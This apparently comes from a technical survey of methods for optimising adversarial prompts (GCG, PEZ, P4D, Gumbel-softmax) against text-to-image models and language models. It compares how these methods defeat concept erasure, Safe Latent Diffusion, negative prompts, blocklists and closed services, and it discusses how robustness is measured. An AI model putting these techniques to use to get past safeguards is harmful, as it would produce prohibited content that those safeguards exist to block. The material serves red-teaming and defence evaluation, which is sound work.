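Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, is the best-known method of this type. Zou and colleagues developed it in 2023 for language models, and Williams and colleagues applied it to image prompts. At each step, it does the following:

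1. Compute the loss and its gradient for the current hard prompt.
2. For each position, list the tokens with the most promising gradient scores.
3. Draw a random batch of single-token swaps from these lists.
4. Run the model on each resulting prompt and keep the one with the lowest loss.

A discrete search that changes one token per step can get stuck at a prompt that no single swap improves, even if two swaps together would improve it. PEZ can change several tokens in a step, but those changes may not work well together.

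AutoDAN builds a prompt from left to right, starting with an opening such as "Image of a" and adding one token at a time. To shortlist candidates for the next token, it adds the gradient's estimate for each token to the log probability that a language model assigns it. CLIP can't supply that probability, so Williams and colleagues used GPT-2. The two models have different vocabularies, so they also needed an approximate mapping between the two sets of embeddings.

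### Random and genetic search

Random search tests arbitrary token swaps without using the gradient. It usually draws the next candidate from a small region around the current point, but in a space with hundreds of dimensions that region rarely contains another token. Projection would then return the token the search started from. Williams and colleagues avoided this by replacing whole tokens at random and keeping the best single replacement in each batch.

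A genetic search scores a population of prompts, keeps the better ones, and produces new prompts by combining parts of them and changing some tokens at random. RIATIG, one of the baselines in the rooster experiments, is a genetic search. Combining prompts can carry over several useful tokens in one step, which is impossible when a search swaps one token at a time.

Neither method needs gradients. They can use any score, including one computed from finished images, so they also work with black-box access.

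### Holding a probability over tokens

Other methods make the choice of token itself continuous. They give each position a score for every token in the vocabulary and feed the model a weighted average of all the token embeddings:

$$w_v = \frac{\exp(s_v/\tau)}{\sum_u \exp(s_u/\tau)}, \qquad \text{input} = \sum_v w_v E_v$$

Gradient descent adjusts the scores $s_v$, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly the weight is spread. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights at a temperature of 1 are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At a temperature of 0.1, the first token gets more than 99.99%. When the search ends, it keeps the token with the highest score at each position.

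In *Jailbreaking Prompt Attack*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2024) use a weighted average of token embeddings as the input, which they call soft assignment. The weights are never negative and add up to one, so the input always lies between real token embeddings, whereas an ordinary soft prompt can move anywhere in the embedding space.

Soft assignment keeps the embedding between tokens, but this doesn't guarantee a good final choice. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the tokens at 0 and 1 had losses of 5 and 1, and the loss was lowest at 0.4. Soft assignment can reach 0.4 by giving 60% of the weight to the token at 0 and 40% to the token at 1. Keeping the heavier token then selects the one at 0, which has the higher loss. Projecting once at the end gives the same result.

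The Gumbel-softmax method is meant to prevent this. It adds random noise to the scores so that the search explores different tokens, and it gradually lowers the temperature so that almost all the weight is on one token near the end. The loss is then close to that of a real prompt. Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, used this method on language models and found that it needed no discrete search afterwards to repair the result.

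### The cost of a step

Suppose each step of a discrete search tests 64 candidates at each of 8 positions. That takes 512 forward passes, plus the forward and backward pass used to rank the candidates. A step of projected search takes one forward and one backward pass. If a backward pass needs about twice the computation of a forward pass, the discrete step takes the equivalent of 515 forward passes and the projected step the equivalent of 3, a ratio of about 170.

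The difference in waiting time is smaller, because a graphics processor can test many candidates in parallel. The difference also matters less when the loss is CLIP similarity, since each candidate needs only the text encoder. With a loss that uses the denoiser, discrete search soon becomes impractical. Without parallel processing, at a tenth of a second per candidate, a step that tests 512 candidates would take 51 seconds, and 3,000 steps would take about 43 hours.

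A step of discrete search does achieve more. Williams and colleagues found that GCG and random search, both testing 512 candidates per step, came close to their best prompts within 25 steps and then improved very little. PEZ improved more slowly but for longer, and its best prompts produced images closer to the originals. GCG's quick start doesn't save computation, because by the estimate above, 25 steps of GCG take as much computation as about 12,900 forward passes, while all 3,000 steps of PEZ take about 9,000.

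The gradient seems to have added little to GCG in this experiment, since random search did about as well. Perhaps testing 512 candidates finds a useful swap often enough that a better shortlist makes little difference. Williams and colleagues leave the question open, but note that the success of PEZ suggests the gradient carries useful information.

Relaxations don't need to test each candidate separately. Cakar and colleagues report that their Gumbel-softmax search took 2.5 minutes and GCG took 81 minutes on the same hardware. But relaxations have many more numbers to optimise than soft prompts do. With CLIP's vocabulary, eight positions have 395,264 scores, whereas a soft prompt of the same length has 6,144 entries. Cakar and colleagues expect the method to struggle more as vocabularies grow, but couldn't separate the effect of vocabulary size from other differences between models.

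Searching without gradients can take much longer. Chin and colleagues compared P4D with Advprompt, an earlier black-box method, using ten prompts for each target. P4D took 20 to 30 minutes per prompt on two Nvidia A5000 graphics cards, and Advprompt took 3 to 5 hours. On models from which Erased Stable Diffusion had removed the target, P4D succeeded with all ten prompts for cars and four for French horns, while Advprompt succeeded with five and three. The difference in time is more convincing than the difference in success, because the French horn results differ by only one prompt and Chin and colleagues had to adapt Advprompt to a task it was not designed for.

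These methods try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. There are more than 10³⁷ eight-token prompts. In 3,000 steps, GCG tests about 1.5 million of them, and PEZ visits at most 3,000.

### Soft prompts against projected prompts

Wen and colleagues included a soft prompt in their test of recovering prompts from images. The soft prompt had eight vectors, the same length as the projected prompts, and the search used only CLIP. The scores are again CLIP similarities between the original and generated images.

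| Method | LAION | MS COCO | Celeb-A | Lexica.art |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt | 0.408 | 0.420 | 0.451 | 0.554 |
| AutoPrompt-SGD | 0.689 | 0.669 | 0.595 | 0.702 |
| FluentPrompt | 0.688 | 0.671 | 0.583 | 0.702 |
| PEZ | 0.697 | 0.674 | 0.602 | 0.711 |

The soft prompt scored lowest on all four datasets by a wide margin. The three projected methods scored within about 0.02 of one another on each dataset, so the choice between them mattered far less than whether to project. The comparison doesn't include random prompts, so it is hard to tell how much of the target a score of 0.408 represents.

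Chin and colleagues compared the two kinds of prompt on models from which Erased Stable Diffusion had removed cars or French horns. One version of each search learned a whole new prompt of 16 tokens or vectors. The other kept the original prompt and inserted a learned token or vector after every three of its tokens. They generated three images per prompt and counted the prompt as successful if a detector or classifier found the erased object in any of them. They tried random tokens as a control.

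| Prompt | Car | French horn |
|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt, random tokens | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| Whole prompt, soft | 33.7% | 25.0% |
| Whole prompt, projected | 40.4% | 62.6% |
| Inserted, random tokens | 22.7% | 18.9% |
| Inserted, soft | 41.5% | 30.1% |
| Inserted, projected | 34.9% | 29.5% |

Projected search did clearly better for whole French horn prompts, but soft prompts did slightly better for both objects when the original wording was kept.

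These reversals are weak evidence. The 0.6-point French horn difference with inserted tokens corresponds to about one prompt in 200. The car test had only 91 prompts. If their results were independent, a difference between two methods would have a standard error of about 7 points, slightly more than the 6.7 points separating soft and projected prompts in either car comparison. Only the 37.6-point gap for whole French horn prompts is too large to be explained by this kind of chance variation, and even that result concerns a single sentence, because all the French horn prompts had the same text and differed only in the random noise from which the images started.

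Errors in the automatic labels could matter too. The French horn classifier was almost perfect on ordinary photographs, but the car detector was right only about 80% of the time. When people checked the images that these models had flagged, they rejected 96% of the supposed French horns from random whole prompts and about 11% of those from projected whole prompts. Chin and colleagues link high error rates to images that look unlike the originals. Their table of error rates covers random, shuffled and projected prompts but not soft ones. If soft prompts also tend to produce images unlike the originals, some of their apparent successes may be labelling errors.

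### Why a larger search space can do worse

Any hard prompt is also a possible soft prompt, because a soft vector can equal a token embedding. The best soft prompt therefore can't have a higher training loss than the best hard one. When soft prompts do worse, either the search failed to find a good one or a low training loss did not lead to good images.

Overfitting is the most likely explanation for the PEZ result. The loss used CLIP's single vector for the whole text, while the denoiser receives features from all 77 positions. A soft prompt can match the CLIP vector through combinations of numbers that no real text would produce, and the loss doesn't measure whether the denoiser can use the remaining features. Real tokens limit this freedom because sixteen tokens from CLIP's vocabulary can carry only about 250 bits, whereas sixteen soft vectors contain 12,288 adjustable numbers.

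If this is right, soft prompts should do well when the loss measures the final task on varied examples. They did in text classification, and when Pham and colleagues trained one vector on 30 pictures to recover the erased concept of churches. P4D's loss includes the denoiser, but P4D offers less protection against overfitting because each search tries to reproduce one picture and uses a single noisy version of it at each step.

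Training on fewer examples should reduce the advantage of soft prompts. Wen and colleagues found a gap of 15.7 points on news topics with the full training set, but only 4.0 points with two examples from each of four classes and 5.8 points with four from each. The smaller gaps fit this explanation, although those tests also used shorter prompts in a different position. Soft prompts still did better with only eight training examples, so a shortage of data doesn't always remove their advantage.

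Overfitting could also explain the reversals in P4D's results. The inserted version has few free vectors when the original prompt is short. A six-token prompt gets two, or 1,536 numbers in total, and the original words still describe the scene. This leaves soft prompts less room to overfit, but it also makes it harder for projected prompts to find a good substitute. For French horns, inserting tokens rather than learning the whole prompt halved the projected success rate but slightly raised the soft one.

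The pattern doesn't hold for every safeguard. Chin and colleagues made five more comparisons on harmful categories. Across all seven, projected search beat soft prompts every time with whole prompts but only four times with inserted tokens. Its lead shrank or disappeared with inserted tokens in all three tests on erased models and in the one test on a negative prompt. In the three tests on Safe Latent Diffusion, its lead grew from less than 1 point to between 4 and 8 points. Having fewer free vectors evidently isn't enough to make soft prompts competitive.

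Another explanation is that the model can't interpret vectors that lie between tokens. Leaving the vocabulary can make a model behave erratically, but it doesn't always. Williams and colleagues cite Khashabi and colleagues for the claim that vectors between tokens mean little to a generative model, yet Khashabi and colleagues' soft prompts performed their classification tasks well. The vectors that recovered churches weren't token embeddings either.

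The step size may also have put soft prompts at a disadvantage. Both PEZ and P4D used the AdamW optimiser with a step size of 0.1. CLIP's released code initialises the entries of its token embeddings at a typical size of 0.02, and the first AdamW step moves each entry by roughly the full step size. If trained embeddings are on a similar scale and the soft prompts used the same setting, one step could move them far from every token. Projection would hide the problem, because it replaces even a distant soft vector with a valid token. This could account for poor soft prompts in general, but it doesn't explain why inserted soft vectors did about as well as projected tokens, unless the surrounding words made large errors less harmful. A fair test would tune the step size for each method and report both the training loss and the score on new images.

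### Where projection loses

In *JANUS*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) argue that replacing optimised vectors with their nearest tokens typically changes the meaning, a problem they call semantic drift. They say discrete search avoids this drift but takes more computation. Their criticism applies best to a search that projects only at the end. PEZ computes every loss at real tokens, so its final step can't introduce an unexpected change as long as it returns a prompt it has already tested.

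In both projected and discrete search, the wording can still drift away from the subject, because a prompt can have high CLIP similarity to a picture without describing it as a person would. Williams and colleagues used a separate sentence model to compare recovered prompts with the ones people had written. Average cosine similarity was 0.440 for PRISM, which revises prompts based on the generated images, 0.397 for a captioning model, 0.355 for AutoDAN with GPT-2 and 0.346 for PEZ. GCG and random search both scored lower than PEZ, so these two discrete methods drifted further in this test.

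In one example from Williams and colleagues, the original prompt described a friendly goblin covered in branches and moss. GCG used the token "criticalrole", the name of a web series about the game Dungeons & Dragons, which evokes fantasy creatures without describing this one. PEZ chose several words closer to the picture, including "orc", "goofy" and "smiling". They suggest that PEZ's gradual updates may make it less likely to rely on a single strong token.

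Chin and colleagues measured how closely the optimised text and the resulting image each resembled the original. When P4D learned a whole new prompt, image similarity was much higher than text similarity at every length they tried. When it inserted tokens into the original prompt, text similarity was lower than image similarity if a new token followed every original one, but overtook it as the insertions became sparser. The researchers measured the two similarities with different models, so the numbers aren't on a common scale and can be compared only roughly. The whole-prompt results mean that a developer's filter looking for paraphrases of known prompts may miss a new one that produces nearly the same picture.

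Nearly all these methods produce unreadable prompts. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, AutoDAN with GPT-2 was the only optimiser whose prompts people could read. Even its readable phrases could be misleading. Its prompt for the goblin picture included "Magic Treefolk", which sounds like a film or game but, as far as the researchers knew, doesn't exist. Without the language model, AutoDAN's prompts were as garbled as the others and its images were further from the originals. One version of P4D inserts tokens into an existing sentence, which keeps the original words readable but not the additions.

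The methods rank differently on language models. Zou and colleagues reported that GCG could overcome the models' safety training while PEZ could not. Cakar and colleagues mention that PEZ underperformed in their own tests, but they give no figures for it, so this adds only limited support. Williams and colleagues suggest that the cause may lie in the models or in the shape of the loss. The goals also differ. An image prompt can get closer to its target with each related word it adds, while GCG's usual loss on a language model rewards one exact opening to the reply. Producing that opening may require a precise combination of tokens, for which testing each candidate would be more useful than following an approximate gradient.

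The table compares the methods when each uses a loss it can compute. "Fidelity" means how well the final prompt produces the intended result.

| Method | Access needed to search | Cost per step | Fidelity | Readability | Use through a text box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt | Weights of every part the loss uses | One forward and one backward pass | High when the loss matches the final task, low after a search on CLIP alone | None | No, needs direct access to the model's input vectors |
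| Projected search | Weights of every part the loss uses | One forward and one backward pass | Good for images, weak in reported tests on language models | Poor, with some relevant words | Yes |
| Gradient-suggested swaps | Weights of every part the loss uses | One forward and one backward pass, plus one forward pass per candidate | High CLIP similarity but less faithful images than PEZ, strong on language models | Poor, unless a language model helps choose the tokens | Yes |
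| Random or genetic search | A score for each prompt, so black-box access can be enough | One forward pass per candidate, or a full image if the score needs one | Random search similar to GCG on images, RIATIG weak in the rooster test | Poor for random search | Yes |
| Probability over tokens | Weights of every part the loss uses | One forward and one backward pass, plus a weighted average over the vocabulary | Comparable to GCG in one study of language models | Poor, unless the loss rewards fluency | Yes, once the search has chosen a token for each position |

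## Transfer to other models and newer text encoders

In most of the searches described so far, prompts were tested on the same model used to find them. Hard prompts sometimes transfer, meaning they also work on other models, but soft prompts rarely do, even where a user could enter them.

### Why text moves between models and vectors usually don't

A soft prompt for Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 768 numbers at each position. It cannot be used with the text encoder in Stable Diffusion 2, which takes 1,024 numbers per position, or with T5, one of the encoders in the newer FLUX models, which takes 4,096.

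Matching dimensions wouldn't be enough, because separately trained encoders have different embedding tables. Suppose one model stores "rooster" at (1, 0) and "barn" at (0, 1), and another swaps them. Both can draw roosters, since each model's later layers have learned to work with its own table. But a soft vector at (0.9, 0.2) is close to "rooster" in the first model and to "barn" in the second. A typed word avoids this problem because each model looks it up in its own table. Wen and colleagues call portability impossible with soft prompts because of these two differences, in dimension and in representation.

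Continuous embeddings can transfer between closely related models. Pham and colleagues' vectors for erased concepts also worked on the original Stable Diffusion. Erasure had left the embedding table and text encoder unchanged, so both models encoded the vectors in the same way.

A shared text encoder also helps hard prompts transfer. If two models use the same frozen encoder, a prompt produces identical features in both, and only the denoisers can respond differently. If the encoders differ, the prompt has to represent the target in each of them. Ordinary words usually do this, because a word like "rooster" accompanies pictures of roosters in almost any training set. There is no similar reason to expect that a meaningless string that moves one encoder's features towards the target will work on another.

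In Wen and colleagues' experiments with language models, optimised prompts transferred well between models, and a fluency penalty during the search improved transfer further. The penalty may help because it favours word sequences that other models are also likely to have seen.

### Transfer between safeguarded versions of Stable Diffusion

Chin and colleagues took prompts that P4D had found on one safeguarded model and tried them on the others. They tested one harmful category and counted a prompt as successful if at least one of three images showed the target. These results are for prompts that P4D learned from scratch.

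| Tested on | Found on Erased Stable Diffusion | Found on Safe Latent Diffusion (maximum) | Found on Safe Latent Diffusion (strong) | Found with a negative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased Stable Diffusion | – | 17.8% | 19.3% | 41.3% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion (maximum) | 94.9% | – | 71.9% | 71.4% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion (strong) | 96.9% | 83.3% | – | 71.4% |
| Negative prompt | 62.2% | 31.1% | 17.5% | – |
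| No safeguard | 81.1% | 55.6% | 47.4% | 90.5% |

Prompts found on the erased model worked on the other safeguarded models 62% to 97% of the time, but prompts found on those models worked on the erased model only 18% to 41% of the time. When P4D inserted tokens into an existing prompt instead, the corresponding ranges were 55% to 94% and 25% to 37%. The percentages in the table are consistent with samples of 196, 90, 57 and 63 prompts, from left to right, which are too large for chance to explain the asymmetry.

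The way Chin and colleagues ran the searches probably explains much of it. For Safe Latent Diffusion and the negative prompt, they switched the safeguard off during the search and on again for the test. Those searches therefore ran on a denoiser that still responded to all the usual ways of evoking the target, and they could settle on ones that erasure blocks. The search on the erased model could use only the ways that still worked after erasure, and most of those also work in the original model.

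Prompts found on the maximum setting of Safe Latent Diffusion worked on the same weights without a safeguard in only 55.6% of cases, although removing a safeguard should make success easier. The random starting noise is an unlikely cause. When Chin and colleagues tried these prompts with ten new starting noises on the model where P4D had found them, an average of 9.6 of them produced the target. The prompts seem to depend on Safe Latent Diffusion's altered guidance in some way that the experiment doesn't identify.

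The table also includes transfer between text encoders. The model with the negative prompt is Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose encoder is a separately trained version of CLIP with the same vocabulary, while the others are based on version 1.4. Prompts from the erased model did worse on version 2.0 than on the two models that shared their encoder. But prompts found on version 2.0 worked on the unprotected version 1.4 90.5% of the time, more often than those found with version 1.4's own encoder. The safeguards also differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the encoder, but a hard prompt can evidently still work with a different encoder when the vocabulary stays the same.

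### Closed services in 2024

Chin and colleagues also tested three models that they treated as closed, using only prompts that had already worked on all four safeguarded models. The success rates were 56.1% on SDXL, 30.7% on Midjourney and 8.8% on DALL-E 3, which refused some prompts and removed the target from most of the images it did produce.

These rates are now mainly of historical interest, since the researchers ran the tests around March 2024 and providers change their models and filters often. The rates are also higher than they would be for an average optimised prompt, because the researchers selected prompts that had passed on all four models, and only about a third had. The prompts came from the version of P4D that keeps the original wording, so that wording may explain some of the success. Testing the original prompts on the same services would show how much the added tokens contributed.

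SDXL's high rate is less surprising given that its weights are public and one of its two text encoders is the CLIP model that Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses.

### Several text encoders reading the same prompt

Stable Diffusion 3.5 has two text encoders from the CLIP family and a third, T5, which Google trained on text alone. FLUX.1 has one CLIP encoder and T5. *Erased, But Not Forgotten* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives the vocabularies as 49,408 tokens for CLIP and 32,100 for T5. The user types one prompt, but the software splits it into tokens differently for CLIP and T5.

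Older optimised prompts work less often on these models. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a new defence, tested prompts from MMA-Diffusion, an earlier gradient-based attack. Without added safeguards, their success rate was 93.2% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 43.3% on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Success rates also fell for two other prompt collections, including one from P4D, but the percentages imply that the number of prompts in those collections differed between the models. The decline can't be attributed to the new encoders alone, because Stable Diffusion 3.5 also has a different denoiser and different training data.

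Prompts in ordinary language seem to transfer better than nonsense strings. *Learning to Sample Effective and Diverse Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) reports a harmless test in which prompts adapted for better pictures on Stable Diffusion 1.4 were used unchanged on other models, including SDXL-Turbo and Stable Diffusion 3. The paper's method still outperformed the alternatives on these models, by an especially large margin on Stable Diffusion 3. The paper attributes this to the diversity of its prompts, but it compares methods of prompt adaptation and doesn't test nonsense strings.

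When a model's text encoders use different tokenisers, a search that optimises one soft prompt per encoder has to project each prompt onto a different vocabulary. The CLIP vectors might project to "red barn" and the T5 vectors to "farm bird", and no single text would give each encoder its projected tokens. The token positions may not line up either, because one tokeniser may keep a word whole where the other splits it into three pieces.

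The search could project onto CLIP's tokens only and run the resulting text through both encoders to compute the loss, but the gradient for a CLIP token contains no information about how a replacement would affect T5's output. Limiting the search to words that are single tokens in both vocabularies would make a common projection possible again, but leave fewer words to choose from. This problem affects a discrete search less, because it can swap pieces of text and run the whole model on each candidate, although it can then shortlist the swaps less accurately. No published experiment appears to have compared these options.

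T5's tokeniser can't represent some of the odd strings found using CLIP. Wen and colleagues found that PEZ sometimes picks emojis, which can represent a scene's content and colours in one token. T5's vocabulary lacks most emojis, so its tokeniser replaces them with a marker for unknown text, and the information they carried in CLIP is lost.

### What a CLIP loss still measures

CLIP similarity is easy to compute for any text, whichever model generates the image, but it predicts the result less reliably when CLIP is no longer the main text encoder. T5 has no matching image encoder, so a search can't replace the CLIP loss with a similarity between T5's features and a reference photograph.

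In FLUX.1, CLIP supplies one vector for the whole text, and T5 supplies the features for individual tokens. The CLIP vector and the step number together adjust the denoiser's layers. Jiang and colleagues report that optimising the CLIP embeddings had a negligible effect on the picture. This is the most direct evidence against relying on a CLIP loss for FLUX. The finding may not hold for Stable Diffusion 3.5, whose denoiser also receives CLIP's features for individual tokens.

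A prompt found with CLIP could still work on FLUX because T5 receives the same text. If the prompt contains "campfire", T5 can encode its meaning regardless of how the search selected the word. The recognisable words in an optimised prompt should therefore transfer, while the meaningless pieces should lose their effect.

Jiang and colleagues tested how well T5's vocabulary supports a search for single words. They took 50 pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they contained a target concept, averaged the differences between the text features in each pair, and looked for the vocabulary entries closest to that average. CLIP's closest entries were all related to the concept, while T5's included "matter", "taking" and "according". They conclude that CLIP captures the similarity of words while T5 captures the meaning of sentences. However, the test covers only one concept, and T5 produces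 a separate feature for every token. This way of finding words failed with T5, but a gradient search might still work.

The same paper tests older attacks on FLUX.1 models after concept erasure. The table gives success rates for painting styles removed by a FLUX adaptation of Erased Stable Diffusion, and for everyday concepts, such as cars, removed by EraseAnything, a method designed for FLUX.

| Attack | Van Gogh, top guess | Van Gogh, top three | Picasso, top guess | Picasso, top three | Everyday concepts |
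|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 2% | 0% | 10% | 25.4% |
| Ring-A-Bell Union | 0% | 6% | 0% | 10% | 56.8% |
| P4D | 4% | 20% | 30% | 84% | not reported |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 2% | 24% | 34% | 82% | 92.8% |

Ring-A-Bell shifts a prompt's text features towards the target and then looks for matching tokens. Its weak results for painting styles fit the vocabulary test. Jiang and colleagues, who propose a rival attack, write that methods built for Stable Diffusion perform poorly on FLUX, but their figures for P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk are often high. They do note that UnlearnDiffAtk often produced collapsed or corrupted pictures. They also describe these attacks as optimising prompt embeddings, so the results may not work as typed text.

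A search took more than 20 minutes per prompt. Jiang and colleagues attribute this partly to the size of T5's input, which has 256 positions of 4,096 numbers each and is nearly 18 times as large as CLIP's. Even at that speed, a developer could test a model with dozens of prompts in a day.

Bad grammar doesn't seem to be a reliable obstacle either. When Jiang and colleagues shuffled the words of "A red car driving on a beautiful mountain highway", FLUX still drew a red car on a mountain highway. This suggests that T5 won't neutralise a prompt just because its words are in the wrong order, but the example is a single prompt made of familiar words, so it is weak evidence about random word fragments.

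### Language models as encoders, and pictures made token by token

Some newer models replace both CLIP and T5 with a general-purpose language model. Alibaba's Qwen-Image, released in 2025, takes its text features from Qwen2.5-VL, which can also answer questions about pictures. No published work seems to have tested projected search through such an encoder, so what follows is inference.

Projection still works, because a language model has an embedding table like any other text encoder. The CLIP loss, however, now comes from a model that plays no part in generating the image. Qwen2.5-VL accepts images, but its developers didn't train it to give an image and its caption similar vectors, so cosine similarity between its features may not mean what it does in CLIP. An evaluator with access to the weights could use the denoiser's loss instead.

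It is harder to predict how odd strings will behave on other models. Projected search has done worse than discrete search on language models that generate text, but those experiments required the model to produce an exact reply, so the result may not apply to image generation.

Autoregressive image generators change the last part of the process. They represent a picture as a sequence of tokens and predict them one after another, as a language model does with words. OpenAI described the image generator that it added to GPT-4o in 2025 as autoregressive. A purely autoregressive generator has no denoiser, so the losses of P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk have nothing to compare. The natural replacement is the probability of a reference picture's tokens:

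$$L(P') = -\sum_{k} \log p\left(y_k \mid y_1, \dots, y_{k-1}, P'\right)$$

Here $y_k$ is the $k$-th token of the reference picture and $P'$ is the hard prompt. The loss has a gradient, and the projection onto the text vocabulary can stay the same. But the loss targets one exact sequence, like the usual loss in attacks on language models, so it may reward copying the reference picture's details more than drawing its subject. This test requires the model's weights, which the providers of the best-known systems don't publish.

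### Services that rewrite the prompt

Many services pass the user's text to a language model that writes a longer, clearer prompt for the image generator. DALL-E 3 worked this way. If the rewriter turns a string of fragments into "a farmyard at sunrise", the optimised tokens never reach the text encoder, and similarity scores for the original string no longer describe the generator's input. Projection still produces a string that a user can type, but an attacker without access to the rewriter can't compute gradients through it. Even if the attacker had the rewriter's weights, the selection of discrete output tokens would interrupt the gradient.

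Rewriting should therefore weaken nonsense strings most and fluent prompts least, since a good rewriter is meant to preserve a sentence's meaning. DALL-E 3's low rate in the tests by Chin and colleagues is consistent with this, but the service also had filters, and the experiment can't separate the effects of filtering and rewriting.

A rewriter whose output varies randomly protects less well against repeated attempts than against a single one. Suppose it keeps the important part of a prompt 10% of the time, and the generator then draws the target half the time. A single attempt succeeds 5% of the time, but 20 independent attempts have a 64% chance of at least one success. An evaluator who tests each prompt once would miss most of that risk.

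### Fluent prompts and scoring the final picture

Recent red-teaming research relies less on optimised token strings and more on prompts written by language models. *Visually Guided Decoding* (2025) uses a language model for a harmless task, recovering prompts from pictures. It criticises nearest-token projection for producing unrelated words that users can't easily edit, and combines the language model with CLIP to write readable prompts without gradients. It still uses CLIP to judge how well a prompt matches the picture, so making prompts more fluent doesn't by itself improve the measure of success.

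Red-teaming papers increasingly change the measure too. Zheng and colleagues argue that similarity is a proxy for a goal with several parts, because a successful attack has to pass the filters, keep the intended meaning and produce the prohibited content. A prompt can score well on similarity and still fail because a filter blocks it or the picture is harmless. Putting the whole system into a differentiable loss would require access to every component and a great deal of computation, so they score prompts by the system's final output. They report a success rate of 43.2% on a fast version of Stable Diffusion 3.5, compared with 25.3% for earlier work.

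Similarity is a poorer substitute with some safeguards than with others. Chin and colleagues tested PEZ prompts they had found using CLIP and pictures from an unprotected model, without any information from the safeguarded one.

| Safeguard | CLIP similarity only | P4D, whole prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Latent Diffusion (maximum) | 24.5% | 25.7% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion (strong) | 28.6% | 34.0% |
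| Negative prompt | 20.6% | 25.4% |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 12.5% | 50.7% |

The similarity search worked nearly as well as P4D against the guidance-based safeguards, which P4D left on during these searches. The similarity search did far worse against erasure, which doesn't show up in CLIP scores. None of these tests included a filter on the text or the generated image, so they leave out part of what Zheng and colleagues want to measure.

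*Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (Ma, Han and colleagues, 2026) looks for prompts that seem innocent but lead to harmful pictures. One language model writes and revises the prompts, and another model assesses both the text and the picture, since a score based on the text alone would miss the harm. The method needs only black-box access, so a change of tokeniser or text encoder doesn't affect how it works. Readable prompts also lack the strange wording that a filter might detect.

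When success is scored from the generated picture, the result depends on the model that does the scoring. Ma, Han and colleagues used three automatic judges to assess FLIRT, an earlier method that also revises prompts using feedback, on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Its success rate was 50.1% with Google's Gemma 3 as the judge, 43.4% with LLaVA Guard, a specialised safety model, and 1.3% with Google's commercial SafeSearch service. The judges may define harm differently, but with a gap this wide, a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which judge was used. Gemma 3 also guided Ma, Han and colleagues' own search, so using it as a judge could favour their method.

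## Defences, and how their robustness is measured

Two teams can test the same safeguard correctly and still report very different attack success rates. The rate depends on how many images they generate per prompt, what they count as a successful attack, which prompts they start from and how many attacks they combine.

### What goes into a success rate

If each image has a probability $p$ of showing the target, the probability that at least one of $n$ independent images shows it is

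$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

Two choices make the same model look weaker in Chin and colleagues' P4D test than in the test used by Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024) in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. First, Chin and colleagues generated three images per prompt and counted any hit, while Gong and colleagues generated only one. A prompt that succeeds in 8% of single images succeeds at least once 22% of the time with three images and 57% of the time with ten. Second, both teams used the same detector for one harmful category, but Chin and colleagues accepted detections at a score of 0.45, while Gong and colleagues required 0.6.

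P4D's test on a model from which cars had been erased shows why a random control matters. Inserting random tokens into the original prompts worked for 22.7% of them, and inserting optimised tokens worked for 34.9%, so optimisation added only about 12 percentage points. Prompts that P4D learned from scratch worked 40.4% of the time.

Chin and colleagues also report a union of 56.6%, the share of prompts on which at least one optimised variant succeeded. The union gives each prompt two attempts, so a single round of random tokens is not a fair control. Two independent rounds of random insertion could reach about 40% if all prompts were equally easy, and somewhat less if they weren't. Each search also gave the optimised variants more chances, because P4D tests an image every 50 steps and keeps the best prompt.

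Pooling prompt lengths has the same effect. On an erased model in one harmful category, P4D succeeded in 54.9% of cases with 8 tokens, 50.7% with 16 and 59.0% with 32, but in 77.9% when success at any of the three lengths counted. Chin and colleagues recommend pooling, which makes sense for a developer who wants to find as many failures as possible, but comparing the pooled rate with the rate from another method's single run is a poor comparison.

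The choice of starting prompts also affects measured robustness. Chin and colleagues kept the 91 of 731 car prompts for which the original model generated a car in at least one of three images and the erased model generated none. This helps avoid counting cars that the erased model would have generated anyway as successes for the attack. However, if the erased model generates a car in 8% of images for a prompt, that prompt still passes the three-image check on that model 78% of the time. Inserting a few tokens changes the image even when the starting noise is the same, so part of the 22.7% may come from generating another image.

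The measured success rate also depends on who or what judges the images. Ma and colleagues report a success rate of 58.7% for their method on FLUX with Gemma 3 as the judge, 49.6% with LLaVA Guard and 1.2% with SafeSearch. They also asked three trained people to assess 220 pairs of prompts and images from FLUX, counting a pair as a success if the prompt looked innocent and the image was harmful. All three agreed on a success in 2% of pairs, a majority did in 11%, and at least one did in 37%, so the rule for combining votes alone changes the result by a factor of 18. The automatic test needed only one harmful image out of three, which may explain part of the gap between the automatic and human results.

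Small samples add uncertainty. Many tests of erased models use 50 prompts per concept. With that sample, three successes give a rate of 6%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 16%. Zero successes in 50 independent tries would still be compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

A safeguard changes which prompts work, so a test that uses prompts optimised on a different model mainly measures whether those particular prompts still work. In P4D's transfer tests, prompts optimised on other safeguarded models worked on the erased model at most 41% of the time, so a developer who had tested it only with those prompts would have underestimated the risk.

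In an adaptive test, the attacker knows about the safeguard and can adapt the search to it. Running an existing attack on the protected model may not be enough, because a safeguard can make the gradient less useful without making the model safer. Athalye and colleagues described this problem, which they called obfuscated gradients, for image classifiers in 2018. Chin and colleagues found that some guidance-based safeguards for image generators were weaker than they had appeared in a direct test.

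A provider could keep its safeguard secret, but an attacker can learn about it from repeated refusals, and someone may publish or leak the details. A defence that depends on secrecy therefore needs a backup.

### Checking the words

Blocking a list of words doesn't stop a projected search, because the search can skip the listed tokens and use the rest. Blocking 1,000 of CLIP's 49,408 tokens still leaves about 85% of all eight-token prompts, or 3 × 10³⁷. Most of these prompts are useless, but the gradient helps the search find the useful ones. In the rooster experiment, the search succeeded with 44.8% of combinations even though ten closely related words were blocked.

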